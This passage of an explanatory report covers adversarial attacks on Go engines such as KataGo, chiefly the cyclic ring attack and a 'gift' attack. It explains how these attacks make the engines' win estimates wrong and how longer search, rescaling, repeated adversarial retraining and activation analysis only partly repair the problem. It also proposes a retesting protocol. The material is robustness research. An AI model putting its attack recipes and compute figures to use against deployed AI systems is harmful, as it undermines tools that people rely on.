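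Pelrine also won games in which JBXKata005 started with 3, 5 and 9 extra stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional with nine extra stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or computer. At the start of the nine-stone game, an estimate close to 100% for the bot would have been right for perfect play and for any ordinary opponent, yet the bot lost.

The researchers don't give the engines' estimates for these games, but the moves at which the engines resigned are indirect evidence of them. In one game without extra stones, the bot could no longer save its ring from move 189 onwards, but it resigned only at move 237, after losing the ring. If the bot resigns when its estimate falls below some limit, the estimate must have been above that limit for most of those 48 moves. The ring still had several liberties at move 189, so capturing it took a long time,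 and the misjudgement lasted much longer than the average of six to eight moves that the expert found in the adversary's games.

Other players have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. An engine's estimate is therefore unreliable against anyone who knows the method, even someone without access to the engine's network.

### Other networks and other weaknesses

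Researchers who have attacked other engines mostly report how often the engines lost, and rarely report the engines' win-probability estimates. The more recent work concerns transformers, in which every point on the board can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. If double counting by local message passing were the whole explanation, a transformer might avoid the problem.

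*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a Go network with both convolutional and transformer layers against the cyclic adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable. They trained a pure transformer through self-play to about the level of a top professional. An adversary trained further against this engine beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits a move.

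Tseng and colleagues also give one direct measurement of the estimate. They built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which White has a ring but Black wins with perfect play. At 512 visits, averaged over ten trials, the transformer engine gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, which is about 80 percentage points too high. When they changed one stone to break the ring, Black was still winning and the engine gave White 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the estimate for White in the first position fell to 6.5%.

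The transformer's vulnerability counts against the idea that convolutional layers alone cause the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because an engine that only plays itself may never meet an opponent who attacks a ring of stones. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error, but their 16-layer network was still easy to attack on a 13 by 13 board, where information has less distance to travel.

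Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't rely on a cyclic group. The adversary set up positions in which a KataGo network from December 2023 needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture a stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade it, and a dead group of the adversary's came back to life. This adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits. In the gift attack, the loss always follows the deciding mistake within a small, fixed number of moves, while in the cyclic attack the gap can be almost any length. The gift attack should therefore make the estimate wrong for perfect play only briefly, but Tseng and colleagues did not publish log-loss curves that would confirm this.

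The evidence on Leela Zero and ELF is older and more limited. Wang and colleagues ran their cyclic adversary against both engines without further training, while its search still assumed that it was playing KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF. Even the best humans almost never beat either engine at these settings. Wang and colleagues did not report Leela Zero's estimates, but if it had put its chance of winning at 99% in each game, only one or two losses would have been expected.

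An earlier attack, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), altered Go positions directly by adding two stones that should not affect the correct evaluation or the best move. The most effective choice of stones misled the networks in more than 90% of cases, and engines with a search of 50 simulations in more than 58%. This resembles the consistency tests in chess, because the original and altered positions should have almost the same value. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo itself had just played a pointless move, which an opponent can't force in a real game.

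Nobody seems to have published log-loss or reliability curves for Lc0 against a trained adversary. The closest evidence in chess is the consistency failures that Fluri and colleagues found in Lc0. Those failures were rare in positions from master games, but large rings of stones are also rare in ordinary Go games. How often a weakness appears in normal play is a poor guide to how often an opponent who knows it can bring it about.

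## What more search, retraining and rescaling can repair

A user who distrusts KataGo's 99% win estimate can let it search longer or rescale the percentage, and its developer can retrain the network on the positions it misjudged. More search and retraining have made the cyclic attack harder but have not stopped it. Rescaling can't help unless it uses information besides the percentage.

### Longer searches

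KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it searches more, but it still usually loses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The adversary's win rate could fall with more search even if KataGo judged the positions no better. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the network without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo may also build fewer rings. To rule out these explanations, Wang and colleagues took positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each at KataGo's last chance to win, and gave it more visits to find a winning move. One set had ten positions, and the other had the six positions in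 which the capture was only three moves away. "Inconclusive" means that KataGo's first choice only postponed the decision.

| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

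More search clearly helps here, but not at every step. In one position, KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits and an inconclusive one at 100,000. It failed to solve the last of the short traps at 1 million visits but solved it at 2.5 million.

All of these games came from the early version of the adversary. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five. At the speed quoted above, a billion visits would take more than four days per move.

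KataGo also won some games at high visit counts because the adversary made mistakes. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at 1 million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position. When it simulated KataGo's search instead of the bare network, it found the winning move in all five, although it needed between 10 and 100,000 simulated visits. If it had won those five games, its score would have been 46 out of 50.

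The table gives move counts, not win probabilities. If more search finds the saving move at the last winning chance, the 99% forecast comes true without having to change. Once the ring can no longer be saved, the forecast has to fall to be accurate.

### Why averaging keeps a shared error

When the search averages its estimates, only the errors that differ from one estimate to the next cancel out. Suppose the network's estimate for the $i$-th position in the search is off by $b + e_i$. The part $b$ is the same for every position with the ring on the board, and $e_i$ varies at random. After $n$ visits the error of the average is

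$$b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the random errors are independent and typically 10 percentage points in size, their average is typically about 0.3 points after 1,000 visits. But if the network rates a doomed ring as safe on every board where the ring is still present, $b$ is about 98 points and stays there even after a million visits to such boards.

To get rid of $b$, the search has to reach positions after the capture, which the network evaluates correctly. While every continuation looks equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the network's prior probability for each move. If each move of a six-move capture has a prior of 10%, about one visit in a million reaches the end. For an eight-move capture, it is one in 100 million. Real searches do better than this once they first reach the capture, because that line then attracts more visits. Still, each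 extra move multiplies the number of visits needed, and the adversary can lengthen its traps much more easily than KataGo can lengthen its search. Even after the search reaches the capture, the displayed average falls only slowly.

*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), a page of KataGo release notes, lists an experimental setting from October 2025, off by default, that lets people reviewing a game help the search. With it on, if the user plays forward until KataGo finds a move it had missed and then steps back, KataGo is far more likely to find that move from the earlier position too. For a doomed ring, the user would have to play forward until KataGo found the capture, so they would already need to suspect that the ring was in danger.

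### Rescaling the percentage

Temperature scaling and the other corrections for human players replace the engine's estimate $p$ with $f(p)$, where $f$ is an increasing function. Every position that KataGo rates at 99% therefore gets the same corrected estimate, whether or not it contains a doomed ring.

Suppose KataGo rates 10,000 positions at 99%. The estimate is right for 9,900 of them, but in the other 100 the favoured side has a trapped ring and wins only 1% of the time. The favourite wins 9,802 games in total, so the best single replacement for 99% is 98%. That estimate is still 97 points too high for the trapped positions, and it is one point too low for the rest.

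| Forecast | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 99% for all positions | 0.101 |
| 98% for all positions | 0.097 |
| 10% for all positions | 2.26 |
| 99% for sound positions, 1% for trapped ones | 0.056 |

The best rescaling achieves less than a tenth of the possible improvement. Lowering the estimates for the trapped positions to 10% would also lower those for the 9,900 sound ones, and the log loss would be more than 20 times as high as with no correction.

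The share of trapped positions also depends on the opponent. Against an adversary, half of the positions rated at 99% might be trapped. The best single forecast for the whole group is then 50%, which gives a calibration error of zero even though each forecast is wrong by 49 points. In ordinary games, the same correction would give 50% in positions that the favourite almost always wins.

Rescaling win probabilities with an increasing function can't reorder positions either. If KataGo gives 99.5% to a trapped position and 95% to a sound one, the trapped position will never be rated below the sound one after rescaling.

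A useful correction needs a second signal that differs between trapped and sound positions. A simple program could detect rings by following connected stones, and a tester could then fit one correction for boards with a ring and another for the rest. This would be better than a single curve, but safe and doomed rings would still share a correction unless the program also counted liberties correctly. The signal could also be the change in KataGo's estimate when the tester alters one stone to break the ring. Nobody appears to have fitted either correction.

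### Training on cyclic positions

Since mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions in which the cyclic attack is under way. David Wu chose these positions by hand from the adversary's games and added contrasting versions, such as the same ring with a different number of liberties.

The network can learn from these games that a ring is doomed only if KataGo's search finds the capture in enough of them. Otherwise the doomed side may win, and the training label will reinforce the network's mistake.

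The change worked against the existing adversary. The last 60-block network from before the change lost all 50 of its games at 200 visits a move. A successor from May 2023 lost 118 of 2,000 games without search, and none of 400 at 1,600 visits a move. The three network designs KataGo was training at the time improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. This took 1,155 GPU-days (days of work for one V100, an older Nvidia chip), about half the compute originally used to train it. The adversary then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in the middle of a side instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the older network fell from 97% to 56%, so it had specialised against the new networks.

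The defence did increase the compute needed for the attack. Judging by eye from the training curve, the researchers guessed that a win rate above 90% at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days, more than four times what the original adversary took.

### Further rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on later networks. One adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's network from December 2023. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary's win rate against the newest network was 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. After 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training the May 2024 network had taken about 41,500 GPU-days.

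The new attack used a larger, oblong ring, and a person could copy it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned the original attack, beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

The researchers also tried much more training, with nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. After each defence, KataGo could usually beat the current adversary and all the earlier ones with a little search. But after the ninth defence, the adversary trained once more and won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

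| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Each adversary in the table had trained against the network in its row or a slightly earlier version of it. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows don't measure a steady trend.

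Every adversary in the nine rounds attacked a ring, but they varied where they built it and the stones they placed inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but the network apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule. The attacks also took far more compute than the defence (5,114 GPU-days versus 282), so the researchers could show KataGo only a few variants.

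The hardened network did better against new adversaries. Two that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Hardening also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from.

### Win rates are not estimates

All of these figures are win rates, and an engine can lose less often without judging positions any better. Wang and colleagues saw this happen with an early KataGo network. As their adversary learned to beat stronger versions, it won fewer games against the early one. Their expert suspected that the early network still didn't see the trap and was saving its groups by accident, because it played many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead.

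Nobody appears to have published the retrained networks' win-probability estimates during these games. The May 2024 network won 44% of its games at 65,536 visits. If it still estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a typical game, as the 2022 network did, that estimate was about 55 percentage points too high. If its estimate fell early in the games it lost, the error might be much smaller.

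Comparing positions that differ only in whether a ring is intact tests the estimate directly. In one of Wang and colleagues' pairs, taken from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone altered the score by at most one point and didn't change the winner, yet many KataGo networks rated the two boards very differently. The only published percentages for such a pair appear to be those for Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which misjudged the position only while the ring was intact.

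### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues used the same pairs to look for where the network goes wrong. They compared activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each main layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels reacted to the ring across the whole board, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable.

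Two more pairs of boards tested whether these channels react specifically to rings. When the ring was safe, the channels still stood out, but less. When both boards had an already broken ring and differed only in the last move, the channels did not stand out.

The researchers then compared the 2022 network, on the same board, with a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. M4 and K15 stood out again, so retraining had changed the parts of the network that react to rings. The new network's estimate could still be wrong. The channels may not be the source of the error, because the retrained network had already begun to diverge from the others after layer 11 and had diverged strongly by layers 21 and 22.

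In principle, these channels could supply the second signal that rescaling lacks, but someone would first have to show that they distinguish doomed rings from safe ones in new games. The evidence so far comes from a handful of positions.

### KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since the last published attack. By mid-2026, the strongest network on its training site had been trained on about 5.9 billion rows of data, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. In the summer of 2026, the project also released a transformer-based network. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reported "fewer misreads in complicated fights" after switching to it, but this is a vendor's general remark, not a test of rings.

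As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published how any of the 2025 or 2026 networks evaluates a doomed ring or performs against an adversary trained to beat it. Greater strength doesn't guarantee less vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer and a convolutional network from scratch, and both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. However, those two networks trained without KataGo's special collection of starting positions, so the result may not apply to KataGo's own transformer.

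### How to retest a current network

The easiest first test uses a fixed set of position pairs, which the tester should choose before anyone runs the new network on them. The set should include doomed rings, safe rings and control pairs without a ring, and strong players or a solver should determine the winner of each position. The tester should ask KataGo's developers which positions the network has trained on and leave those out.

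For every board, the tester records the raw value and the searched value at, for example, 512, 4,096 and 65,536 visits. The tester reports doomed and safe rings in separate tables, because a network that had learned to give every ring a low chance of survival would do well on the doomed ones and badly on the safe ones. Five failures in 100 unrelated pairs would put the true failure rate for positions of that kind between about 2% and 11%.

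Next, the tester plays several older adversaries against the network, again choosing ones whose games KataGo has not trained on. Several are needed because some attacks transfer better than others. The adversary from the ninth round won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never played, while another adversary trained against the same hardened network won only 4% at 256 visits.

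As in a self-play test, the program logs KataGo's estimate at every move, and the tester keeps all the games, won and lost. The tester then averages the estimates at one fixed move, such as move 100, across the games and compares that average with KataGo's win rate.

Finally, the tester trains a new adversary against the network. In 2024, 293 GPU-days, or about three weeks on eight Nvidia A6000 cards, were enough when training started from an existing cyclic adversary. A second run from an early, non-cyclic version could reveal other weaknesses, as it did with the gift attack. If a run fails, the tester should report how much computing it used, because the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found its attack.

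The same log of estimates is needed for games against the new adversary. A network that wins 70% of these games and estimates its chances at about 70% at move 100 is still exploitable, but its forecast is right on average. If a network wins 95% but still estimates a 99% chance of winning when a ring of its stones is doomed, it has become harder to beat, but its estimate is still wrong in the positions where a player most needs it.
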